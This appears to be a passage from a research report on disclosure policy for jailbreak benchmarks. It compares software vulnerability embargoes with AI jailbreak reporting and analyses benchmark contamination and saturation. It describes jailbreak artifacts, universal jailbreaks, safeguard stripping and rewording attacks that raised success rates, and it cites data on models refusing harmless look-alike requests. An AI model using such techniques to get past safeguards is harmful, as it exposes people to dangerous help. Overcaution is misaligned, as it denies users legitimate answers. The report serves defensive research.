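A jailbreak artifact is the part of a benchmark most like exploit code, because it works as it stands and someone with little skill can copy it. The findings on exploit code therefore apply to it fairly well, at least for the direction of the effects. Publishing an artifact before the developer has a defence probably leads to earlier attacks, and there is no sign in Cyentia's data that it would also speed up the repair.

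Organisations repair Google and Microsoft products quickly, but developers can repair hosted models even faster because one update reaches every user at once. Attackers also can't download the defence and compare it with the previous version, as they can with a software patch, so they can only send more requests and see what changes.

Unlike a software patch, which usually removes a particular flaw, a defence against a jailbreak may stop one wording and miss a close variation. A jailbreak can therefore still be useful as a starting point for variations after the developer has blocked it. For the same reason, outside researchers need to see at least some jailbreaks to test whether a defence also stops variations.

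The finding about busy periods may also apply. A repository that publishes a hundred new artifacts on one day gives a developer a hundred problems at once, which a small developer could take weeks to deal with. Releasing them in batches would be only a small inconvenience to researchers.

Householder and colleagues found exploit code for about one in 25 known software flaws. That low rate doesn't apply to a repository of artifacts, which starts with attacks that have already worked on at least one model. Its entries resemble the few flaws with public exploit code rather than the average flaw.

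Companies that run hosted models could measure the effect of publication directly, since they can log what users send. The makers of a benchmark could give these companies a set of new artifacts privately, then publish a randomly chosen half after 30 days and the rest after 90. Between those dates, the companies would count attempts to use artifacts from each half or close variations of them. Because the halves were chosen at random, a difference between their counts would show the effect of publication, which none of the software studies could establish.

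### Harmful requests compared with test cases

A plain harmful request is more like a test case, an input for which the tester knows the correct output. For a calculator, a test case might be dividing by zero, where the correct output is an error message. Publishing that test case doesn't reveal a way to make the calculator fail. Similarly, a request that a model should decline doesn't include a method for getting the model to comply.

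The studies of attack timing therefore have little bearing on plain requests. They measure what happens after attackers learn about a weakness, and a request that the model correctly declines does not reveal one. RAND's rediscovery rate is also irrelevant to requests that anyone can write. In this respect, requests are much safer to publish than artifacts.

Publishing a model's result on each benchmark request is closer to announcing a software flaw than publishing only the requests is. If a table shows that a named hosted model answers request 214 in full, attackers can use that weakness immediately, so the evidence that attackers watch announcements applies. An overall refusal rate for the same model is much less useful to them. Benchmark makers can publish the requests and the overall score right away and withhold the failures on individual requests until the developer has dealt with them.

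People who remove safeguards can also use a benchmark's requests to check whether their changes worked, much as programmers use a test suite to check a new version. None of the disclosure studies examines attackers who modify a product they already control and test the result, so these studies shouldn't count as evidence for or against this use. That evidence has to come from experiments on safeguard removal.

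### Stripped models compared with products that never get a patch

Old, unsupported software is the usual example of a product without patches. Its owner is normally a potential victim who would be safer with an update and may want one, but the owner of a model stripped of its safeguards has good reason to refuse an update.

The most favourable finding for full disclosure is that attacks in Mitra and Ransbotham's data began sooner but also ended sooner, probably because firms had protected themselves. That benefit doesn't carry over to stripped models, because nothing makes their misuse end sooner. Suppose attacks on a software flaw would run from day 100 to day 400 under limited disclosure, and from day 0 to day 300 under full disclosure. They would last 300 days either way. But if publishing a benchmark helped someone produce a stripped model 100 days earlier, people could misuse it for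 100 extra days.

Pressure on vendors can still help with future models, because a developer embarrassed by a public test may train its next release more carefully.

An open-weight model with its safeguards intact is a different case. A bank might download one to answer customers' questions, and an attacker might use a published jailbreak on the bank's service. Much like the organisations in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, the bank has reason to install a safer version but may delay because of the cost of testing and switching. Slow updating, early exploit code and the difference between vendors all matter here, and a published artifact could stay useful against the bank long after the developer releases an improved model.

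Software studies can't show how much sooner stripped models would appear if a benchmark were public, because a 98-day head start for exploit code doesn't indicate how long it takes to remove a model's safeguards. If people already strip a new model within days of its release, a public benchmark can save them only a few days. But if developers learn to make removal take months, a public benchmark could make stripped models available much earlier, adding a longer period of misuse that nobody could later cut short.

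## Disclosure rules for software flaws and jailbreaks

A researcher who finds a software flaw now usually tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and they call the period of silence before publication an embargo. They settled on this practice after years of trouble, first with secrecy and then with immediate publication. AI companies have adopted parts of the system for jailbreaks, but their rules differ, and some offer researchers no suitable place to send a report.

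### From secrecy to a 45-day limit

In December 1988 the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, shortly after a self-replicating program invaded many defence and research computers. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with such threats. People sent new flaws they found to CERT, which checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was ready. Because nothing became public without a fix, vendors had little reason to hurry. According to the security writer Schneier (2001), many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

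Frustrated researchers began posting flaws on public mailing lists, sometimes with working exploit code. Elias Levy, whose company SecurityFocus published flaws immediately, defended the practice in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*. He said many vendors dismissed a flaw as theoretical until somebody wrote an exploit for it.

In October 2000, CERT's coordination centre, CERT/CC, took a middle position by announcing that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It could publish earlier if attackers were already using a flaw, or later if the fix required a change to an established standard. It still refused to publish exploits because it believed they harmed far more people than they helped.

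The research director of a security training institute objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC still uses the 45-day limit, and replies in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that large organisations already find it hard to meet, so a shorter one wouldn't help. CERT/CC also warns that if nobody discloses flaws responsibly, the people who find them will feel forced to publish on their own.

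Microsoft wanted vendors to have more control. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that five recent computer worms had all exploited flaws with published step-by-step instructions, and that some of the worms reused the published code and file names. Culp argued that administrators didn't need such details, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Culp also argued that publication had not pushed users to protect themselves, since few people had installed even the patches that had been available for a year before the worms spread.

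Schneier replied a month later that vendors deny vague reports, and that only demonstration code lets outsiders check whether a patch works. He measured the harm from a flaw by its "window of exposure", the area under a graph of danger over time. Secrecy can keep the danger low but make it last much longer. Schneier still favoured giving vendors a few weeks' notice, and he opposed distributing easy-to-use attack programs. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems if attacks would cause serious harm. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the publication date and how much technical detail to release.

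Disclosure timetables are harder to keep when a flaw affects many vendors. In October 2001, a Finnish research group found a serious weakness in software used to manage network equipment and decided not to publish it because the problem was so large. CERT/CC coordinated the repairs. According to Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram, it blamed the long delay on the number of vendors involved.

### Google's 90-day rule

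For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to make a flaw public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so slow fixes left users exposed even if researchers kept quiet. It therefore adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline, which it has revised several times.

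| Policy | If a fix arrives in time | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| CERT before October 2000 | Details published with the fix | No publication |
| CERT/CC since October 2000 | Details normally published after 45 days | The same |
| Project Zero before 2020 | Details published with the fix | Details published on day 90 |
| Project Zero in 2020 | Details published on day 90 | The same |
| Project Zero since 2021 | Details published 30 days after the fix | Details published on day 90 |

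Since February 2015, Project Zero has also allowed a grace period of up to 14 days if the vendor has a fix on the way.

Project Zero's 2020 policy gave vendors a reason to finish patches early, because each day saved would give users another day to install the patch before the flaw's details were published. But Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches. Vendors also still worried that details would come out before most users had updated. The team responded by adding a separate 30 days for installation. Willis conceded that this delay makes it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test the patch and look for similar flaws.

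In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week, naming only the vendor, the product and the dates. Willis (2025) explained that companies that build products from another firm's components often take a long time to pass on its fixes, and that with early notice they know to expect one. The trial was still running when the team last updated *Reporting Transparency* in November 2026.

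From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90-day deadline and another 238 in the grace period. Google published the remaining 60 without a fix. The team also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years. These are before-and-after comparisons by the people who set the rule, but they agree with the independent finding that early disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner.

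Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. A typical report covers only one of the several flaws needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have managed without the report. This argument is much weaker for jailbreak artifacts, which can be used without further work. A missed deadline would therefore be more dangerous for a jailbreak than for most of the flaws Project Zero reports.

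### A Windows flaw from report to publication

On 13 October 2014 Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows handled user profiles at log-on. Its 90-day disclosure deadline was Sunday 11 January 2015 (both dates are from eWeek's *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure*).

Microsoft planned a fix for February and asked Google for more time, but Google refused. Security Affairs reported that Microsoft then moved the fix up to January, but its monthly release fell on 13 January, two days after the deadline. Microsoft asked Google to wait until then, and Google refused again. On 11 January, Google published a description of the flaw and, according to Naked Security (2015), sample code.

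Microsoft protested the same day. In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Microsoft's Chris Betz wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that most customers can do nothing until their vendor sends an update, so early details mainly help criminals. In eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions*, Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero said that a deadline stops vendors from withholding details indefinitely and lets users demand a faster response.

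The deadline seems to have brought the fix forward by several weeks, but Google's refusal to wait two more days gained nothing, because Microsoft had already committed to a date. A month later Google (2015) introduced the grace period and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends or US public holidays. Under those rules it would have waited for the January fix but not for the February one. Under the rules in force since 2021, it could have held back the technical details until 10 February, giving users four weeks to install the update.

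### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Proposals to adapt this process to AI are several years old. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of harm from AI as largely ad hoc and called for a structured process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. It also found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

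In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both know the reporting channels first-hand but also have an interest in improving them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

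Both companies that accept reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an ongoing search for universal jailbreaks in released models. The program also aims to give people a central, legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier program that invited researchers to attack a defence before the company deployed it.

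Participants in the weapons programs must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the rules that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's participants need express consent to disclose even jailbreaks the company has resolved. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a powerful jailbreak could do great harm before the developer blocks it. But an NDA with no end date lets developers delay fixes without public pressure, as vendors could under CERT's early system. It may also stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same flaw.

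The companies also grade the severity of reports, often by unpublished standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but reports could also go unanswered because safety teams are overworked.

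Google has given a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack. They also argue that fixes need not take long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

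A developer can block a particular attack while it works on the general weakness that makes jailbreaks possible. Google is probably right that nobody can remove that weakness quickly, but slow repairs are a reason for a longer deadline, rather than for having no reporting channel. Google's own Project Zero applies its 90-day rule to hardware, which can be very slow to fix. It extended the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases, including to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors.

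### An open program and a severity scale

Anthropic's program for cyberattack jailbreaks is much less restrictive than its weapons program. It began after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's launch over concern about its hacking abilities. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They attribute this openness to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The program pays nothing and covers only cyberattack jailbreaks of one model.

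In July 2026 Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading these jailbreaks, developed with industry partners. It has five levels, from 0 for a finding that is only informational to 4 for a critical one, and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Graders add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
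- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", grading stops at level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which graders can raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is that nobody can fix the weakness soon. Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same result today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

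This is close to measuring the counterfactual effect of publication. On the fourth question, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for ease of discovery, and one that is already public gets the highest score. Publishing a new, unpatched jailbreak in a benchmark can therefore raise its severity.

Benchmark makers could use a scale like this to decide which artifacts need an embargo, but they would have to grade the attack technique as well as the request stored with it. For example, an answer to one of StrongREJECT's deliberately low-risk requests adds little to existing tools. But if the attack text that produced the answer also works on requests for expert help with malware, the attack is far more serious than the benchmark's examples suggest.

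A public scale partly addresses the complaint about secret grading, since outsiders can dispute a score if they know how the company reached it. It doesn't settle who should do the grading. Anthropic still reviews jailbreaks of its own models, and the rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent low scores on the individual questions.

### One report for many companies

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is designed for reporting flaws that affect many models. A reporter fills in one form with as few as six required answers, and the system produces a standard report that the reporter can send to several developers, incident databases and security agencies. It doesn't store the reports by default, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of reports on unpatched flaws.

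One of the recipients is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. CERT/CC can also give a flaw a standard identifier and publish a note about it. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI, at its launch in July 2026, was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

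Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would credit and pay the reporter and publish figures on how often each model fails and how long repairs take. Until one exists, they ask companies to publish their grading standards and to let researchers warn other developers and governments.

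The main difficulty is that an embargo becomes harder to keep as more organisations learn the secret. Project Zero usually declines to share its reports with third parties because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC shares reports with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose own products aren't affected. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would have to choose between these approaches. It would also need a common deadline, or the slowest company could delay publication for everyone. The number of vendors involved caused a similar delay in publishing the network flaw in 2001.

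### What makes an embargo useful

An embargo reduces harm only if somebody can fix the flaw, has a deadline for doing so, and can get the fix to the people at risk. A simplified version of Schneier's window of exposure shows why. Let *a* be the daily harm while only a few attackers know a jailbreak and *b* the daily harm once it is public. If publication would bring a fix in *T*₀ days and an embargo would bring one in *T* days, the embargo does less harm when

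$$a\,T < b\,T_0$$

Suppose a secret jailbreak causes 1 unit of harm a day and a public one causes 10. If immediate publication forces the developer to block it in ten days, the total harm is 100 units. If an embargo keeps it secret until the developer blocks it on day 30, the total is 30 units. But if it stays secret with no deadline and the developer takes 300 days, the total is 300 units, three times as much as with immediate publication.

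A jailbreak of a hosted model often meets the conditions for a useful embargo. One update protects every user, so Project Zero's extra 30 days for installation are unnecessary. However, the embargo often has no deadline, because the NDAs let the company decide when, if ever, the researcher may speak. Somebody also needs to test the defence against close variations of the jailbreak before the embargo ends.

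An embargo helps much less with an open-weight model already in circulation, because no fix reaches the existing copies. With the same invented figures, immediate publication of a jailbreak would cause 10,950 units of harm over three years if nobody fixed it. A 90-day embargo would delay the higher rate of harm and reduce the total by about 7%, to 10,140.

These figures matter most for businesses that run an open-weight model with its safeguards intact. They can add a filter in front of the model or switch to a newer version, so an embargo can help them if they hear about the problem. An early notice like Project Zero's could name the affected model and the publication date without revealing the attack.

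The two traditions give opposite advice about a flaw that nobody will fix. Project Zero publishes the details when a vendor declines to patch it, partly to make vendors take reports seriously. Schneier would withhold them if the system were critical and the potential harm serious. Schneier's exception is the better guide for an artifact that draws dangerous weapons information from an open-weight model, because publishing the artifact can't get existing copies of the model fixed.

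### Whether a benchmark counts as a flaw report

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They distinguish fixed benchmarks, which allow standard comparisons, from the open-ended testing and real-world observation that uncover many serious risks. But a benchmark can contain evidence of particular flaws, so whether it needs coordinated disclosure depends on what each part contains.

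A jailbreak artifact that works on a named model fits the definition of a flaw report, as does a table showing which plain requests that model answers. A benchmark's harmful requests, judge and written design don't fit it, because none of them identifies a system that fails. An overall refusal rate is more like Project Zero's early notice.

In 2000, CERT/CC decided to publish software flaws but not exploits. A benchmark maker could likewise publish the requests and describe the kind of attack used while withholding the exact text of working attacks.

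Some benchmark results concern safeguard removal. For example, a benchmark might show that a small amount of retraining makes an open-weight model comply with harmful requests. That would count as a flaw under the broad definition, and the developer deserves to know before its next release. But there is no patch to wait for, so a long embargo would mainly keep the public from learning how weak the safeguards are. Researchers can report the finding without publishing the retraining method.

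### What a fixed delay would achieve

A fixed delay would help most for artifacts that work on hosted models and that attackers don't already have. The benchmark's makers would privately send each artifact and a publication date to every affected developer, then retest the artifact shortly before that date. CERT/CC's 45 days seems a sensible starting point for a hosted service. If a developer had a defence almost ready, a short grace period would avoid a repeat of the Windows dispute.

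The delay also hurts defenders. Small developers and university researchers outside the private group would have to wait for examples they could use to test their own systems. Once the large companies have blocked the artifacts, the published set will be less useful for measuring how well their models resist new attacks, because a good score may show only that the companies acted on the warning.

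A fixed date shouldn't force the release of every artifact in full. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness, but even they would keep complete attack texts and harmful answers confidential after a fix and let researchers describe their work only at a high level. Schneier's argument about demonstration code still applies, because outsiders can't confirm a repair from a general description. That is a good reason to publish the text of less severe artifacts after the delay. For the most severe, an independent tester could check the repair and publish the result without the attack text.

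For open-weight models, an embargo is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the weights that everyone will download. Anthropic's bounty on a defence it hadn't yet deployed shows that outside researchers can test a system at this stage. A benchmark's makers could likewise test an unreleased model with new artifacts, giving the developer time to retrain it or postpone its release. Businesses that keep the safeguards would then start with a more resistant model, although anyone who wanted to remove them could still try.

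## Measurements of how public safety tests lose validity

Publishing a benchmark could make its scores less trustworthy even if nobody used it to remove safeguards. Developers can train on the public requests, deliberately or by accident, and their models may then refuse those requests more reliably than other, equally harmful ones. This exposure to items later used to score a model is called contamination. Researchers first studied it in tests of ability, such as mathematics exams, but studies from 2025 and 2026 are also relevant to safety tests.

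### How a model becomes familiar with a test

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which information about a test can reach a model. Each route has its own remedy, and keeping the test private closes only the first.

| What reaches the model | Main remedy | Importance for a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| The test items, in any wording | Keep the items private | High |
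| The sources behind the items | Control which sources go into training | Low |
| Later events that settle the answer | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended | Low |
| The general pattern of the items | Alter the items or generate new ones | High |
| Answers found during the test | Isolate the model and review its activity | Low, unless the model can search the web |

The ratings in the last column take into account that a model can gain an advantage on a refusal test just by recognising the requests or their style, because the right response to every harmful request is the same. A private test in the same style as a public one is therefore vulnerable too. This differs from a mathematics exam, where contamination matters because the model may have seen the answers.

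Test items can enter a model's training data by accident because developers collect text from the web and from older datasets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured this overlap in one large collection of safety text. The collection contained exact or close matches for only 2 of AdvBench's 520 requests, but for 196 of 1,000 prompts from another public set, BeaverTails, including 185 exact copies. The researchers could exclude the overlapping prompts from their results because they had the training data, which outsiders usually don't have.

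Developers also deliberately train models on benchmark requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests from HarmBench, wrapped each in several jailbreaks, and trained models to respond as they would to the plain request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a similar set of attacks covering 200 HarmBench behaviours.

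A score can mislead even if the model never trains on the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model that would each decline 95% of harmful requests, tests them all on the same 200 public requests, and releases the one with the best score. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the winner will score about 97.6% on average, by luck. On new requests, it would fall back to 95%. Developers can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of items and reporting its score on another. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did this when comparing attack methods, using 41 HarmBench behaviours to choose a configuration and 159 for the final results.

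A model whose safety has really improved declines unfamiliar harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher safety scores also tended to decline more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of these harmless requests. A high refusal rate can therefore come partly from general caution, and testing with new harmful requests alone wouldn't reveal this.

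### Four ways to look for contamination

The most direct check is to write new items that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. Other people who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved the old and new problems about equally fast, and two models trained only on older data did about equally well on both. But some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets.

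A team could adapt this method to refusal tests in four steps:

1. Writers study a sample of the public requests and produce new ones with the same mix of topics, length and directness.
2. Reviewers who don't know which requests are new check that each clearly deserves refusal, then try to pick out the new ones.
3. Testers send both sets to each model under the same settings, and one judge grades all the answers without knowing which set they came from.
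4. Testers repeat the comparison with models trained before the original benchmark became public.

Paraphrasing the public requests takes less work than writing new ones. Angulo and colleagues advise testers to choose the kinds of rewording before they see any scores, make sure the rewording doesn't change the ability being tested, and report results for the original and reworded versions with margins of error. They treat a gap larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, that the model has learned the pattern of the test. Keeping the ability unchanged is difficult for refusal tests, because a slight change of wording can make a request less clearly harmful.

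Comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's publication can separate contamination from a difference in difficulty. If the older models decline 4 percentage points fewer of the fresh requests than of the public ones, the fresh requests are probably a little harder. If the gap for newer models is 9 points, contamination may account for only about 5 of them. This estimate is uncertain because newer models also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse.

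Marker strings are the simplest way to check whether a model has trained on a benchmark. The benchmark's creators put a unique random string in every file, so developers can search their training data for it and remove the files. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. If it does, the model has almost certainly trained on text containing the string. If it doesn't, the model may still have trained on the requests, because people often copy them without the marker, as JailbreakBench probably did when it borrowed from AdvBench. A marker also can't stop a developer from deliberately training on the requests.

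Developers rarely publish enough information to replace these checks. Angulo's team had two outside coders examine evaluation papers and developers' documents, and none of the documents addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about classifications, so the audit's detailed percentages are rough.

### What a nine-point gap means

Suppose a model declines 97% of 500 public requests and 88% of 500 fresh equivalents. The gap is 9 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

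$$9 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{97\times 3}{500}+\frac{88\times 12}{500}}\;\approx\; 9\pm 3.2$$

or roughly 6 to 12 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The gap also matters more than it may seem to, because the model answers 60 of the fresh requests but only 15 of the public ones, a fourfold difference.

The margin-of-error formula assumes that requests are independent, but many public ones are nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-identical partner. Removing close duplicates left only 207 of the original 520. Counting near-duplicates as independent can therefore make a result look more precise than it is. For a model with a 97% refusal rate, the margin of error is about ±1.5 points with 520 independent requests, but ±2.3 with 207.

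Contamination is only one possible cause of a nine-point gap. The fresh requests may be harder, less direct or more ambiguous, or cover topics on which the developer allows more discussion. The model may also have received different instructions with each set.

The judge can also create a gap. Hong and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge can grade the same answer differently depending on the accompanying description of the harmful behaviour. Fresh requests need new descriptions, so the wording of those descriptions could change the score even if the model behaves the same way. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges and found that they agreed closely on whether a model had declined a harmless request, but much less on whether it had given harmful help.

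*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports errors its researchers found in their own scoring. One judge labelled 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks because it checked only whether the model had refused. Another counted a response as a refusal when the model had just repeated the prompt. Most of the errors in measuring refusal made models look safer than they were, and the researchers warn that nobody looks for a mistake when the result is that no attack succeeded.

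### Results with new and reworded requests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares the accuracy of ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Accuracy on the new prompts fell most for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 91.0% to 33.8%, and least for one of IBM's guards, by 6.5 points.

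These figures overstate the problem for some guards. The public prompts included several hundred harmless ones, while the new set had only ten, so a guard that let almost everything through would score much better on the public set. One version of Meta's Llama Guard scored 51.1% on the public set and 24.8% on the new one. It blocked between 19% and 27% of the new harmful prompts, about the same as the 21.8% it blocked across all the harmful prompts in the study, so the drop in its score comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

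Qwen3Guard blocked 82% of harmful prompts overall but at most 36% of the new ones. However, the new prompts weren't equivalent to the others. Young wrote them in a less direct style, with plausible professional reasons, and one of his examples is just a question about what protects against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably allow. He acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

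Golchin and Wetter rewrote the public requests to remove the openly alarming language while trying to preserve the harmful purpose. They tested ten models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Requests tested | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The judge applied a stricter standard to the reworded requests, counting an answer as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the increase. The models apparently relied heavily on alarming words. This is a serious weakness in the tests, but contamination needn't be the cause, because a model that had never seen AdvBench could learn the same habit from any collection of bluntly worded harmful requests.

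Part of the increase could also come from requests with legitimate uses. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that including such requests in a benchmark makes attacks that heavily rephrase them look more effective than they are, because the rephrased version may ask for something any developer would allow. Golchin and Wetter told their judge to consider the original harmful purpose, but information about a subject can serve that purpose and still be acceptable to give. Repeating their experiment on ClearHarm, whose requests have no legitimate use, would show how much of the increase remains.

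A narrower comparison found a much smaller effect. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested detectors of harmful prompts on a public set that shared a source with their training data. On the 412 test prompts that were least like the training data and whose attack strategies were absent from it, the detectors' F1 score fell by only 2 to 3 points. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The 412 prompts still came from the same test set, so prompts from elsewhere might have caused a larger drop.

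The drops in these studies range from 2 points to more than 80, largely because some of the new prompts differ from the old ones much more than others do. None of the three studies matched new requests to old ones as carefully as GSM1k did, so we still don't know how much of a typical refusal score comes from the model having seen the test.

### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. To measure saturation, the team compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

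$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. *S* is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable, and the team calls 0.7 or above high. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, it calculates the error as if a test of *n* items had only √*n*.

The formula gives 0.89 for StrongREJECT, 0.87 for AdvBench and 0.58 for HarmBench when applied to the safe-answer rates for the original wording in Golchin and Wetter's data. The five best models on AdvBench each gave harmful answers to at most two of the 207 requests. HarmBench still separates models somewhat better, as its top five each gave between one and ten harmful answers to 200 requests. The evidence on JailbreakBench is weaker. The guards Young tested misclassified an average of 9% to 28% of its prompts, depending on the category, but that average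 includes some very weak guards.

Saturation can be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues say that if every model passes a valid test, the task may really be solved. Models that decline nearly all bluntly worded harmful requests have learned something useful, though results with reworded requests show how narrow that ability can be.

Keeping a test private may not prevent saturation. Akhtar's team found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A hidden set can show whether scores on the public set are inflated, but it can't stop models from improving or learning a familiar style.

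*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 popular benchmarks on five kinds of risk, including how long their results stay reliable. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the 2025 paper gave most public benchmarks almost no credit for longevity.

A saturated refusal benchmark can still help people check whether they have removed a model's safeguards. Well-trained models score almost the same on AdvBench, so it is now of little use to developers comparing safe models. A model stripped of its safeguards still scores very differently, because it refuses few of the benchmark's requests.

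### Tests that can be renewed

If public tests lose validity, one response is to make them easy to replace. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) start with 200 HarmBench requests and run existing attack methods against four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of jailbreaks. They keep the jailbreaks that work on the most models and use them as a fixed test for other models. To renew the test, they repeat the process with different random choices, newer attacks or newer models.

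The most successful version, with 500 prompts, succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models not used to build it, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. But a harder test doesn't necessarily compare models better. HarmBench clearly separated 75.6% of the possible pairs of models, while this version separated only 71.1% because so many of its prompts worked on nearly every model. Another version, which spread its prompts evenly over the original requests, succeeded less often (73.3%) but separated 84.4% of the pairs.

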